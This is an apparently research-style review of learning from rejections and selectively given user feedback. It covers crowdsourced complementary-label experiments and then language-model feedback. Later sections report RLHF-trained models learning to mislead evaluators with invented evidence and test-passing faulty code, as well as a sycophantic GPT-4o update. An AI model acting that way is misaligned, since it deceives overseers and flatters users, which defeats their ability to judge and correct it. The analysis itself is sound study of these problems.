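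A training method is *consistent* if it is guaranteed to reach the best possible classifier as the data grow. Wang, Ma and colleagues extend the subtraction method to photographs with several correct labels, but they still assume that each class has a constant rejection rate. They list this as a limitation and say that designing consistent methods for the instance-dependent case, where choices vary between items, is "very challenging" because it is hard to estimate how the labels arise for each item. The August 2026 review by Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, presents the selected-completely-at-random assumption as a relaxation of earlier requirements and doesn't offer a consistent method for the instance-dependent case.

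One guarantee that does cover such choices comes from *partial-label learning*, in which each item has a set of candidate labels that includes the right one. A single rejection is the special case where the set contains every option but one. The *ambiguity degree* γ is the highest probability, over all items and all wrong options, that a wrong option stays in the candidate set. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama cite Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011) and Liu and Dietterich (2014) for the result that a classifier can be learned by fitting the candidate sets if γ is below 1.

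Whenever a classifier gives a wrong answer, an annotator rejects that answer with probability at least 1 − γ. Rejections therefore contradict the classifier at least (1 − γ) times as often as it errs, and if unlimited rejections never contradict it, it makes no errors. The developer doesn't need to know how annotators choose. In the accuracy estimator's terms, the catch probability is at least 1 − γ for every possible classifier.

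Under uniform choice, γ is (K − 2)/(K − 1), or 0.5 with three classes and 0.89 with ten. It is 1 if nobody ever rules out a tempting wrong option, such as "dog" for the cats that always get "not lorry". When γ is 1, the guarantee no longer holds, but learning may still be possible. For example, the rule that gave each class its own rejection also has γ = 1, yet a developer who knew the rule could learn everything.

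The guarantee has demanding conditions. Liu and Dietterich's version assumes that some classifier in the family is right on every item. This matters in the blurred-animal example, where γ is 0.9 but the answer that rejections contradict least often is "dog", even though most of the photographs are of cats. The rejected options must also be wrong. If annotators rule out a tempting wrong option only 1% of the time, a classifier that always chooses it is contradicted on only 1% of those errors. Crowd workers rejected the right class about 4% of the time in one of the image sets collected by Wang, Mai and colleagues. At that rate, a classifier that was always right would be contradicted more often on the same photographs.

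### When people only flag errors

A user who objects to some answers and ignores the rest produces a different kind of data, with some confirmed errors and a large remainder that mixes errors with correct answers. *Positive-unlabelled learning* deals with such data. "Positive" refers only to the class that people label, which here is wrong answers. The subtraction method already treats each class this way. For cats, it takes the photographs marked "not cat" as confirmed non-cats and the others as unlabelled.

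If users flag every error with the same probability c, the chance of a flag is c times the chance of an error. Ranking answers by how likely they are to attract a flag then ranks them by how likely they are to be wrong. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that labelled examples are often the easier ones to obtain or the "more obviously positive" ones. They let the propensity depend on an item's features x:

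e(x) = P(flag | error, x).

They call this *selected at random*. The name resembles MAR, but they note that all such data are, strictly speaking, MNAR, because only errors can be flagged. They reserve *selected not at random* for cases where flagging depends on how likely an item is to be positive even after controlling for its features.

If the developer knows how likely users are to flag each type of error (the propensity), weighting can correct the training data. If users flag a certain type of error a quarter of the time, each flag represents four errors on average, three of which are unflagged and treated as correct in training. The developer counts the flagged answer as an error with weight 4, then adds a copy of it as a correct answer with weight −3 to cancel the three errors treated as correct. This gives an unbiased estimate of the loss.

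Wrong propensities bring the bias back. Suppose users flag 10% of these errors and the developer assumes 25%. Each flag should represent ten errors but counts as four, so the estimate includes only 40% of them. Assuming too low a propensity makes errors seem more common than they are.

As with the 1,000 rated answers, nobody can estimate the propensities from the record if they can take any value. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features, and estimate the propensities and the classifier together. In their experiments, allowing for selection improved the classifiers even though the propensities were unknown. The assumption is reasonable if, for example, users' flags depend only on an answer's topic. It is much less reasonable if users notice the same signs of error that the classifier relies on. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*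 (2018), a survey, gives the example of a patient whose decision to see a doctor depends on the severity of their symptoms, which is also evidence of the disease.

Biased selection can cause harm mainly by distorting the estimated frequency of positives. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) tested this on images of clothing. Three equally common types of garment counted as positive, but the 3,000 labelled examples contained more of one type than of the others. A standard method did poorly, largely because the imbalance made it misestimate the share of positives in the whole set. The same method was robust to this selection when it was given the true share.

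### Does rejecting obvious errors preserve the ranking?

Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, assume that if one item is more likely than another to be positive, it is also more likely to receive a label. Under this condition, a score learned from the labels ranks items correctly by how likely they are to be positive, although the score does not give the probabilities themselves. A suitable threshold then turns the score into a classifier.

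The table applies the condition to four answers from an AI system. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Answer | Chance that it is wrong | Chance that a user flags it if it is wrong | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

For A, B and C, users most easily notice errors in the answers most likely to be wrong, so ranking the three by how often they are flagged gives the correct order. But it exaggerates the differences. A is three times as likely as C to be wrong and 15 times as likely to be flagged. Answer D might be a fluent paragraph with an invented reference. A program that looks up references would give it a 90% chance of being wrong, but users rarely check them, so D is flagged less often than B even though it is more likely to be wrong.

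"Obvious errors are rejected first" therefore meets the condition only if answers whose errors are more obvious to users are also more likely to be wrong. The condition tolerates some mismatch. D is 1.5 times as likely to be wrong as B, so the order would still hold if users noticed B's errors up to 1.5 times as easily as D's. In the table, users notice B's errors six times as easily. Systems that produce convincing errors are likely to break the condition, and a reward model trained on users' objections would then learn to score answers like D above answers like B.

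*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* derives a similar margin for scores that depend on an estimated quantity.

This 2026 paper shows that if the estimate is off by at most a fraction ρ, two items keep their order whenever one is more than (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times as likely as the other to be positive. That ratio is 1.5 for an error of up to 20% and 3 for an error of up to 50%. A small error can therefore only swap items with similar probabilities, but a developer who knows little about what users notice can't assume the error is small.

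The experimental support for the condition comes from data built to resemble it. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) reproduced the procedure of Kato and colleagues, in which a neural network scores the positive examples and the researchers label the highest-scoring ones. The labelled examples are therefore the most obvious to a network, but they may not be the most obvious to a person. The 2020 paper also notes that this selection shifted the data only slightly.

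For an overseer who chooses among several options, the equivalent condition is that she rejects an option more often the less likely it is to be right. Someone who favours obvious errors tends to do this. But if she always names the *most* obvious error, she never rejects either the right answer or the most tempting wrong one. Her rejections then don't distinguish between those two, just as labelling every animal "not lorry" didn't distinguish cats from dogs, so they don't help a classifier with the comparison it is most likely to get wrong.

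## Experiments in which annotators chose the wrong option

The results so far mostly rely on a rule for how people choose what to reject that was either assumed or taken from students' exam answers. For *CLImage*, Wang and colleagues let people choose which option to reject. They used photographs whose true classes were already known, so they could see which wrong options people named and how often people rejected the right one by mistake.

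The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who earned three US cents for every ten images. For each image, a worker saw four class names drawn at random and picked any one that didn't apply. Three workers labelled each image, each with a fresh draw of names. The images came from two standard collections, CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR has 50,000 tiny training photographs, sorted into either 10 or 20 classes. The researchers took sets of 10 and 20 classes from Tiny ImageNet, with 500 training images per class.

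### What people rejected

In the ten-class CIFAR set, workers most often rejected "airplane" and "automobile", but when the picture showed a vehicle, they tended to reject animals such as "bird" and "cat". In the Tiny ImageNet sets, familiarity seems to have mattered more. Workers often rejected "pizza", "torch", "iPod" and "tractor", and seldom "cardigan", "alp", "bannister" or "snorkel". Yu and colleagues had predicted both habits, that annotators would name classes that look least like the picture and classes they know.

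Annotators with the first habit leave close confusions unmentioned. For a classifier that mistakes cats for dogs, the catch probability would therefore tend to fall below the one in nine that the uniform assumption implies. Wang and colleagues don't report catch probabilities, but anyone could calculate them for a given classifier, because they released the labels and the true classes are public.

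The random menus limited how often workers could act on these preferences. Any one name appears on only 40% of menus with ten classes, and 20% with 20 classes, so workers couldn't reject a favourite more often than that. But a random menu doesn't force anyone to reject a tempting option, because four names always include at least three wrong ones. With ten classes, a worker who always picked the most obvious error on the menu would reject the most obvious of the nine wrong classes 40% of the time, the next 27% and the third 17%, and would never reject the two most tempting.

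The real workers were much less consistent. Across the whole ten-class CIFAR set, they rejected the most frequently rejected class only 1.56 times as often as the least frequently rejected one. This ratio understates their preferences, because they tended to reject vehicle labels for animal pictures and animal labels for vehicle pictures, and these tendencies partly cancel out in the total.

Workers asked to name a wrong class named the right one between 2.8% and 5.2% of the time, depending on the image set. These rates are low partly because even random choice would name the right class only 10% of the time with ten classes and 5% with 20. Compared with random choice, workers made 61% fewer errors on the ten-class CIFAR images and 44% fewer on the 20-class version. People did better by this measure when they gave the ten-class images ordinary labels, although that task is harder. They made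 78% fewer errors than random choice, according to Wang and colleagues.

### What the choices cost in training

To measure the effect on training, Wang and colleagues compared the human labels with synthetic ones, which a program drew uniformly at random from only the wrong classes. The table gives test accuracy in percent for forward correction, the method that trains a model to predict which option annotators will reject. The last column shows the accuracy when the researchers gave the method the true transition matrix of the human labels, including the rate of false rejections. They computed this matrix from the true classes of the training images, which a real developer wouldn't have.

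| Image set | False rejections | Ordinary labels | Synthetic rejections | Human rejections, uniform choice assumed | Human rejections, true matrix supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 10 classes | 3.9% | 82.8 | 64.2 | 34.8 | 38.1 |
| CIFAR, 20 classes | 2.8% | 63.8 | 21.5 | 8.0 | 20.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 classes | 5.2% | 68.7 | 36.3 | 23.9 | 30.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes | 3.2% | 63.9 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 10.6 |

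On the ten-class CIFAR set, accuracy fell 29 points when human labels replaced synthetic ones. Extra labels recovered only part of the loss. With all three workers' labels for each image and the true matrix, accuracy reached 49.8%, still well below the accuracy with a single synthetic label per image.

Even these figures overstate performance, because the researchers used ordinary labels on held-out images to decide when to stop training. When training ran to the end on the ten-class CIFAR set, the model given the true matrix overfitted more than the one that assumed uniform choice and was less accurate (28.9% against 34.1%). A blend of the true matrix and the uniform one worked better than the true matrix alone.

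### Noise, class bias and individual images

Human labels differ from the synthetic ones in three ways. Annotators' choice of which label to reject depends on the image's class, it may also depend on the individual image, and they sometimes reject the correct label. Wang and colleagues removed these differences one at a time.

They first tested whether it matters that errors depend on the image. They replaced every human label with a random draw from the measured transition matrix, which keeps the class preferences and the error rate but breaks any link to the particular photograph. Accuracy barely changed. Eight of the nine methods they tried did slightly *worse* on the redrawn labels, by at most 3.5 points, on both CIFAR sets. The link to individual images did no visible harm and may have helped a little. One possible reason is that people make their mistakes on unclear pictures, whereas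 redrawing spreads the same number of mistakes over clear ones too.

Next they deleted the false rejections, a quarter at a time. Accuracy rose with each step and came close to that of the synthetic labels. They then compared the partly cleaned human labels with uniformly chosen labels with the same amount of noise, and found almost the same accuracy. They also generated uniform labels with an error rate meant to match the workers'. Forward correction reached 37.1% on these, about two points more than on the human labels. This suggests that noise accounts for about 27 of the 29 points lost.

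One false label in 25 can do so much damage because a rejection contains little information to begin with. With ten equally common classes, a reliable "not cat" lowers the chance of a cat from 10% to zero. If 3.9% of rejections wrongly reject the true class, "not cat" lowers the chance only to 3.9%. Under uniform choice, these errors cut the information in each label from 0.152 bits to 0.037, a loss of three-quarters.

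Forward correction also gives false rejections a high loss when it assumes that there are none. If the model assigns a 99% probability to a photograph showing a cat, the label "not lorry" produces a loss of about 2.2 and "not cat" a loss of 6.8. The loss for "not cat" grows without limit as that probability approaches 100%, so training discourages confident predictions. If the matrix instead sets the rate of false rejections at 3.9%, the loss for "not cat" at 99% is about 3.2.

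The finding that class bias hardly matters needs more qualification. Mai and colleagues calculated that the workers' labels on the ten-class CIFAR set contain 0.081 bits each, twice as much as uniform choice would give at the same error rate. On the 20-class set, they contain 0.053 bits each, whereas uniform choice with 2.8% noise would give only 0.009. Most of the usable information on that set therefore came from the unevenness of people's choices and errors. A method that assumes uniform choice can't use that information, which fits the jump from 8.0% to 20.3% when the researchers supplied the matrix.

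The uneven spread of errors hurt some methods. Wang and colleagues tested five training losses designed to tolerate noise. All five did 12 to 23 points worse on the workers' labels than on synthetic labels of similar noisiness. The best of them fell from 41% on the synthetic labels to 18% on the workers' labels. A method that tolerates evenly spread noise may therefore still fail when people make the errors.

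### Choosing a model without ordinary labels

Choosing a learning rate with complementary labels alone, rather than ordinary labels, lowered accuracy by up to about five points when the researchers used the better of two selection criteria for each method and image set. One criterion was the converted accuracy estimate, and the other scored how well the model predicted the rejections. A developer wouldn't know in advance which criterion was better, and with the worse one the loss reached 10.6 points.

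People's choices can't be the main cause of this gap, because it was larger on the synthetic labels. Even with the better criterion, one method lost 12.3 points and forward correction lost 10.8 on those labels, although every rejection was true and uniformly drawn. Classifiers trained on synthetic labels could lose more accuracy, since good settings brought them above 60%. But the result shows that complementary labels can be a poor guide to model selection even when people didn't choose the labels.

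### How far the results carry

*CLImage* gives the best case for dismissing instance dependence, but its design left little room for instance dependence to appear. CIFAR photographs are small and mostly show one thing. The ten classes include only a few pairs that people easily confuse, and "dog", the class closest to "cat", was missing from 60% of the menus. When "dog" did appear with a cat photograph, the worker could always reject a more obviously wrong label instead. The result may not carry over to exam questions with three deliberately tempting wrong answers, or to long answers in which an overseer may object to any sentence.

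Two other studies suggest that the particular image matters more in busier scenes. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), from which *CLImage* takes its menu size and choice of image collections, people gave ordinary labels to CIFAR images. A table of how often each class is mistaken for another could not reproduce their errors. For example, they tended to write "man" for pictures officially labelled "flatfish" that also showed a man. In *ComRank* (2025), Zhu, Gao and colleagues argue that when images have several correct labels, annotators' biases on individual images make methods based on the uniform assumption ineffective.

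Wang and colleagues discuss three other ways to collect the labels. Longer menus would take annotators more effort. Yes/no questions would also produce some ordinary labels, and the researchers expected them to be noisier but didn't test this. The third option is to leave the right class off the menu, which they could test because many of their random menus happened to omit it. On the ten-class Tiny ImageNet set, workers who saw such menus had much the same preferences as the rest, so the preferences didn't come from people avoiding the right answer.

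The experiments also use at most 20 classes. The researchers had planned to use all 100 CIFAR classes, but gave up when existing methods couldn't learn even from perfect uniform labels. All of these experiments use pictures that any adult can recognize. Text and expert tasks, where the case for complementary labels is strongest, remain untested with human annotators. Yin and colleagues used text, but their rejections were synthetic.

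### When a vision-language model chooses

*ACLImage* (2025) repeated the exercise with a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about pictures, in place of the workers. For each image, the model received four random class names and had to choose one that did not describe it. Mai and colleagues report that the model rejected the correct class on 0.24% of the ten-class CIFAR images, compared with 3.93% for the workers. But its choices were more uneven, since it rejected its most-rejected class 3.26 times as often as its least-rejected class, compared with 1.56 times for the workers.

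A check for false labels would therefore have favoured the source with the stronger selection. Stronger selection and fewer false labels may be connected, since someone who makes only easy rejections will rarely make a mistake.

The model's rejections were better for training than the workers'. With forward correction and a matrix estimated from five true labels per class, accuracy on ten classes was 56.6% with the model's rejections and 39.3% with the workers'. On 20 classes, the model's rejections gave 25.4%, higher than even the perfect uniform labels, at 20.5%.

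### Bias by design

If uneven choices can contain more information than even ones, a developer might make them uneven on purpose. Mai and colleagues do this with a procedure called bias-induced constrained labelling, or BICL:

1. A neural network trained without labels converts each image into a list of features, and a clustering program sorts the images into as many groups as there are classes.
2. For each group, a computer draws four class names at random. Every image in the group gets this same menu, in shuffled order.
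3. A vision-language model picks a name from the menu that doesn't fit the image.
4. The developer estimates the transition matrix from five true labels per class and trains a classifier with a method that uses the matrix, such as forward correction.

Because each group has a fixed menu, a rejection indicates which group the image probably belongs to. If "trout" is on the menu for only a few groups, "not trout" suggests that the image belongs to one of those groups, and so to one of the classes that dominate them. On the 100-class version of CIFAR, one BICL label leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among 24 equally likely classes, compared with 99 after a uniform label.

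The table gives percent accuracy with forward correction. The last column comes from a control experiment in which the researchers kept the uniform labels but trained directly on as many true labels as BICL uses to estimate its matrix.

| Image set | Uniform rejections | BICL | Uniform rejections plus five true labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 10 classes | 65.0 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR, 20 classes | 20.5 | 50.8 | 46.0 |
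| CIFAR, 100 classes | 5.5 | 46.7 | 44.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 4.0 | 32.2 | 27.2 |

The headline result, a rise from about 6% to 46% on 100 classes, comes from comparing the first two columns. Comparing BICL with the third column is fairer, because both methods then have the same 500 true labels. In that comparison, BICL leads by 2.2 points on 100 classes and by at most five on the other sets. A developer could therefore get most of the gain over uniform labels alone by adding a few true labels and leaving the rejections unbiased.

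On every dataset except ten-class CIFAR, BICL did better than asking the vision-language model for the right class. With 100 classes, training on the model's ordinary labels gave 36.5%. However, BICL also benefited from the true labels and the network that formed the groups.

The vision-language model's judgment about what to reject contributed almost nothing. In one test with 20 classes, the researchers gave each true class its own menu of options, which left out the right answer. Picking from these menus at random led to 69.8% accuracy, compared with 68.9% when the vision-language model picked. The useful bias came from how the researchers assigned the menus. BICL is therefore good evidence that a designer can put information into rejections, but we can learn little from it about overseers who choose freely.

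The procedure's accuracy is also sensitive to its settings. Sorting the 100-class images into 150 groups instead of 100 reduced accuracy from 46.7% to 37.0%. Asking the vision-language model for the number of an option instead of its name halved the information in each label, and accuracy fell by about eight points.

### The entropy argument

Mai and colleagues explain their results with the lower limit on error mentioned in the last section. Let Y be the true class, Ȳ the rejected one, X the image and K the number of classes. H(Y | Ȳ) is the uncertainty about the class that remains after the rejection, and I(Y; X) is the information that the image gives about its class, both in bits. Then

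error ≥ [H(Y | Ȳ) − I(Y; X) − 1] / log₂(K − 1).

They show that when every rejection is true, uniform choice maximizes H(Y | Ȳ), so any bias lowers the limit. They say this is why biased labels train better classifiers.

The proof starts from a standard result, Fano's inequality, which gives

error ≥ [H(Y | X) − 1] / log₂(K − 1).

H(Y | X) equals H(Y) − I(Y; X), and replacing H(Y) with H(Y | Ȳ), which is never larger, gives the limit above. Fano's inequality already holds for every classifier, whatever labels it learned from, and is at least as strict as that limit. More informative rejections therefore only weaken the limit, and don't let a classifier do better than Fano's inequality permits. For clear photographs, the image almost determines the class, so I(Y; X) is close to H(Y) and the limit falls below zero under every labelling rule. An error rate can't be negative, so the limit then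 excludes nothing.

Label sets with less remaining uncertainty still tended to give better classifiers, but this is an observed pattern with an exception in the study's own results. On ten classes, the *ACLImage* labels leave less uncertainty than perfect uniform labels (3.02 bits against 3.17), yet they gave lower accuracy.

Restricting each class to a few options doesn't always reduce uncertainty. Mai and colleagues constructed a ten-class example in which it raises the uncertainty from 1.2 to 3.1 bits, because most classes end up with nearly the same options. When they drew biased matrices at random and kept four random options per class, the uncertainty fell in all 10,000 trials at each of three sizes. For uncertainty to fall, the options have to differ between classes, as they usually do when drawn at random.

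### Why the bias has to be known

In *LIBCLL*, a software toolkit for complementary labels, Ye, Mai and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test that separates the effect of bias from the effect of not knowing about it. For ten-class CIFAR, they generated labels that each correctly named a class the image did not belong to, but with a strong bias in which class was named. The accuracy of a method that ignored the bias fell from about 65% under uniform choice to 24%. Forward correction, when given the correct matrix of how often each wrong class is named for each true class, rose from 65% to 80%. When they supplied a wrong matrix, accuracy dropped.

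A similar gap between methods appears with the BICL labels. On 20 classes, forward correction reached 50.8% accuracy, while the method based on the selected-completely-at-random assumption got 5.0%, no better than guessing. With uniform labels, the two were only three points apart.

Uneven rejections therefore help only when the method is given their pattern. A designer who sets the menus can keep that pattern fixed and measure it with a few true labels. When overseers choose freely, the pattern varies. The workers favoured vehicles in one image set and pizza in another, the vision-language model's choices were more uneven than the workers', and a small change in the wording of the question altered which options the model rejected. A matrix measured on one task may therefore be wrong for the next. Measuring it again takes true labels, which are hardest to get for questions that no single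 expert can answer.

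## Feedback that people choose to give to language models

The annotators in the image experiments had to reject something on every menu, but someone using a language model can ignore a bad answer, move on to another question or close the window. Here, the catch probability π is the chance that the user objects to a wrong answer.

### How often users respond

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant for Google's own developers. The 372 developers in the sample sent about 36,000 messages but clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on only about 200 of the answers (0.6%). With so few ratings, the worst-case bounds on the share of good answers would be more than 99 percentage points wide.

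Users reveal more in their follow-up messages than through the buttons. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up, which marked about 7% of all messages as negative and 1% as positive. Its labels matched human readers' labels for 75% of a sample. This method covers 13 times as many answers as the buttons do, but tone still reflects only how an answer seemed to the user. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer can be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or satisfied with a plausible answer that contains a subtle mistake.

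*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that positive feedback makes up 1.25% of user messages, and explains that people often end the conversation once they are satisfied. Someone who believes a wrong answer may also leave without giving feedback, and the log looks the same in both cases.

People give feedback far more often when researchers ask them to. In a trial reported in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), participants had to send feedback on a genomics assistant after each completed analysis. They sent 96 reports for 111 conversations (86.5%), and individual rates ranged from 67% to 100%. The 86.5% figure is approximate because one analysis could take several conversations.

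Some counts of unprompted feedback are high. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare anonymous models, and WildChat comes from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. Feedback here includes praise, complaints, rephrased requests and requests for missing information. It appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message onwards, it appeared in 109 of 111 messages.

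These rates don't describe users in general, because they exclude everyone who left after one answer. The later counts cover only people who kept going, often because they hadn't yet got what they wanted. The LMSYS conversations also came from an earlier dataset that contained only conversations with feedback.

Developers with millions of conversations have to find the feedback automatically, which adds another selection step. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on their hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

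### How the rated conversations differ

Researchers with access to company data treat rated conversations with caution. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, uses a random sample of about 100,000 conversations for most of its analysis. It uses a separate sample of 100,000 conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings only to study satisfaction, because that sample may have "strong selection bias". *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that people may be more likely to rate conversations that went very well or very badly, the pattern that an exponential tilt can't represent.

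For each collection, Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 prompts whose answers drew praise, 1,000 whose answers drew complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones. The researchers read the prompts and found that users tended to praise the model for complying with inappropriate requests.

In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise had the highest quality of the three groups, perhaps because users appreciated good answers to specific, demanding questions. In LMSYS they had the lowest, and many were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules. Praise can therefore indicate a good answer on one site and a safety failure on another, so a correction that works for one site may not work for the other. The comparison covers only feedback that the automatic detector can find.

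### Errors that people miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people notice. They asked five language models to summarize news, describe products and explain how to do things. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious and others assertive. Crowd workers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them. The table leaves out refusals.

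| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers | First rate as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

If crowd workers never marked a correct answer as wrong, the last column would estimate π. Any false alarms would make the true π lower than those estimates. The crowd workers' figures rank the assertive answers as the most accurate and the cautious ones as the least, while the researchers' figures give the opposite order. Unequal catch probabilities can cause this kind of reversal when an evaluator compares systems.

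The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their rates have standard errors of about five percentage points. That is too imprecise to show whether assertive answers contained more errors than cautious ones. But the crowd workers clearly missed most of the errors in the assertive answers.

Overall ratings contain even less information about factual errors. Hosking and colleagues modelled quality scores from a separate group of crowd workers and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), but the direction of cause is unclear because good answers may sound more confident.

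In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a *reward model* on human judgments to predict which answers people will approve of, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models on two tasks before and after this training.

In the first task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. One reward model imitated human judgments on this task, and another was trained on general preferences from the LMSYS website. In the second task, the model wrote a program. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the collection.

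They then hired 35 people to judge the answers about stories and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program. The table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the last two columns, a wrong answer counts as caught if the evaluator didn't approve it.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training | π before | π after |
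|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Across all questions, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely improved. Every answer to the questions in the table was still wrong, but a developer who counted only the wrong answers that evaluators caught would see that count fall by 26% to 44%.

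The evaluators' comments suggest why. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After training, they were more consistent, and the invented evidence in them was more convincing. Evaluators usually caught faulty programs from the earlier model with their first test, but some from the trained model passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as code that would crash on unusual inputs.

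*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later reported serious problems in the training code. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The code also left the stories out of the reward models' input.

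Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study.

A reward model that hasn't seen the story can penalize a bad argument but not a false claim about the plot, so its probability of catching errors that only the story reveals was close to zero. The human evaluators had the full story and still approved more wrong answers, so their results show what can happen when training penalizes only the errors visible on the surface. But they are weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues consider the general risk real and note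 that it has already occurred in products trained on user feedback, which differs from the judgments of paid annotators.

### Automatic judges miss some of the same errors

A developer might try to make up for missing user feedback by having a language model judge every answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how well such judges recognize a repaired error. They had a model introduce easily overlooked errors into good answers. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. They then had the same model and a smaller one try to improve the damaged answers, with and without a complaint about the problem.

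Complaints helped both models repair their answers. The larger model repaired 96% of the answers with a complaint and 86% without one, while the smaller model repaired 78% with and 43% without. But when only the version with the complaint had repaired the problem, a stronger model acting as judge preferred that version in just 55% of the larger model's cases and 81% of the smaller model's. Otherwise, it chose the unrepaired answer or declared a tie.

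On real complaints, the judge preferred the repaired answer 34% and 54% of the time. These two figures are less reliable because human checks of which answers had been repaired agreed only weakly with the automatic checks.

In a further test, the larger model judged the smaller model's answers. It preferred the repaired answer 88% of the time for problems it could fix without help, but 72% of the time for problems it could fix only when given a complaint. An automatic judge may therefore be least reliable on the errors for which the system most needs feedback.

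### How training can lower the catch probability

Training on complaints can lower π even if no individual error becomes harder to spot. Suppose that error type i makes up a share f_i of all errors, and that users catch a fraction c_i of them, so that π = Σ f_i c_i. Suppose also that each round of training removes the same fraction of each type as users catch. The share of type i that remains is then proportional to f_i(1 − c_i), and

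π_new = Σ f_i c_i(1 − c_i) / Σ f_i(1 − c_i) = π − Var(c)/(1 − π),

where Var(c) is the variance of the catch rates across all errors. A variance can't be negative, so π falls in every round unless users catch all types of error equally often.

Suppose a system makes 100 errors in every 1,000 answers, of which 60 are obvious and 40 are subtle. Users catch half of the obvious errors and 5% of the subtle ones.

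| Rounds of training | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors that users catch | π | Total errors if the developer assumes π is still 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 32 | 0.32 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 38 | 16.9 | 0.25 | 53 |
| 2 | 15 | 36.1 | 9.3 | 0.18 | 29 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 34.3 | 5.5 | 0.13 | 17 |

After three rounds, recorded errors have fallen by 83%, but actual errors have fallen by only 58%. The system still makes about 42 errors per 1,000 answers, while the developer would estimate 17. The remaining errors are mostly subtle, so further complaints will remove few of them.

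Training can also make the same errors more convincing. Wen and colleagues measured this effect by comparing answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Hosking and colleagues found a possible sign of the same effect, though they describe their evidence as preliminary. Llama 2 13B, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models in their study at the same level of perceived quality. The models also differed in many other ways.

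π won't necessarily fall, because obvious and subtle errors may have a common cause, such as a habit of guessing, and training that removes it would reduce both. Wen and colleagues compared each model only before and after training, so their results don't show whether π would keep falling over several rounds, as it does in the table.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

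OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs data. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases.

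The episode is better evidence that users like flattery than that selection in which answers get rated skews the feedback. If people like answers that agree with them, agreeable answers would earn higher ratings even if every user rated every answer. Selection would add to the problem if, for instance, flattered users clicked thumbs up more often than users who were grateful for a correction. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether this happened, because it doesn't report how often users rated different kinds of answer. Asking a random sample of users for ratings would remove the selection but not the preference for flattery.

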